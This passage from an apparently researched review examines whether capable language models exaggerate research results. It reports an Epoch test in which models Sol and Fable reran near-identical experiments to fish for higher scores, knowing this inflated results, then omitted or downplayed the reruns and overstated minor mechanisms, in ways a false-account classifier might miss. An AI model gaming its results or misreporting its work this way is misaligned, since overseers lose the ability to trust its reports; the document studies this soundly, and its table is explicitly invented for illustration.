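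After adjustment for how much its method slowed training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying earlier techniques. Fable's method brought no improvement. Both models then reran nearly identical experiments, which gives random variation more chances to produce a high score. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

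The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they built on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. So Anthropic's classifier for false accounts might not have flagged them.

Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, had similar faults. GPT-6 Astra based its method on a partial version of the published one without saying so. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to the score.

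Reporting one's own work differs from summarizing someone else's. A model that summarizes a paper has a fixed text to follow, and a reader can check the summary against the paper. In Epoch's test, the models chose which experiments to run, which results to keep and which to mention, so a reader would have needed the experiment logs to notice the problem. The models were also supposed to succeed, and an honest report would have had to admit failure. Nobody gave models a comparable reason to favour the treatment when they summarized a clinical trial.

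The closest human comparison is therefore a scientist who puts spin in an abstract, rather than a journalist who exaggerates the claims in a press release. Epoch's test is good evidence that capable models can overstate their own results, but it does not show that capability increases this tendency, because Epoch did not compare the write-ups with ones by much weaker models or by people who had failed at the same task.

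### Separating capability from training

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared several developers' original models with versions given extra training to sound warmer. The warmer versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average, 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general trivia. If a company changed its assistant's tone while improving its capability, errors caused by the new tone could therefore look like a result of greater capability.

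The Pythia comparison held training constant and varied size, but its models had not gone through preference training. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse. The organizers tested entries on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, with and without instruction tuning. Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes for showing the effect robustly.

A similar study of research summaries would need to test models of several sizes from one family, each before and after preference training. The invented results below show why it would need both comparisons.

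| Summaries that exaggerate | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30% | 20% |
| After preference training | 35% | 45% |

Before preference training, the larger model exaggerated less than the smaller one (20% versus 30%). Preference training raised exaggeration by 25 percentage points in the larger model, to 45%, but by only 5 points in the smaller one, to 35%. Capability therefore increased exaggeration only by strengthening this training's effect. Someone who tested only the finished models would miss this and might blame capability itself.

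In the closest existing comparison, Belem and colleagues tested three GPT-5.4 models and found that the larger ones exaggerated certainty in news sentences less often than the smallest. They tested only finished products, so they could not separate the effect of size from that of preference training. The three models may also have been trained differently despite sharing a version number, because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones and may use different data or rewards for each size.

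The saved versions would all need some instruction tuning to produce summaries. Researchers should measure capability directly at each stage, since preference training can change it. They should hold the papers, prompts, temperature and length limit constant, and have blinded human coders score certainty and causal strength as well as scope.
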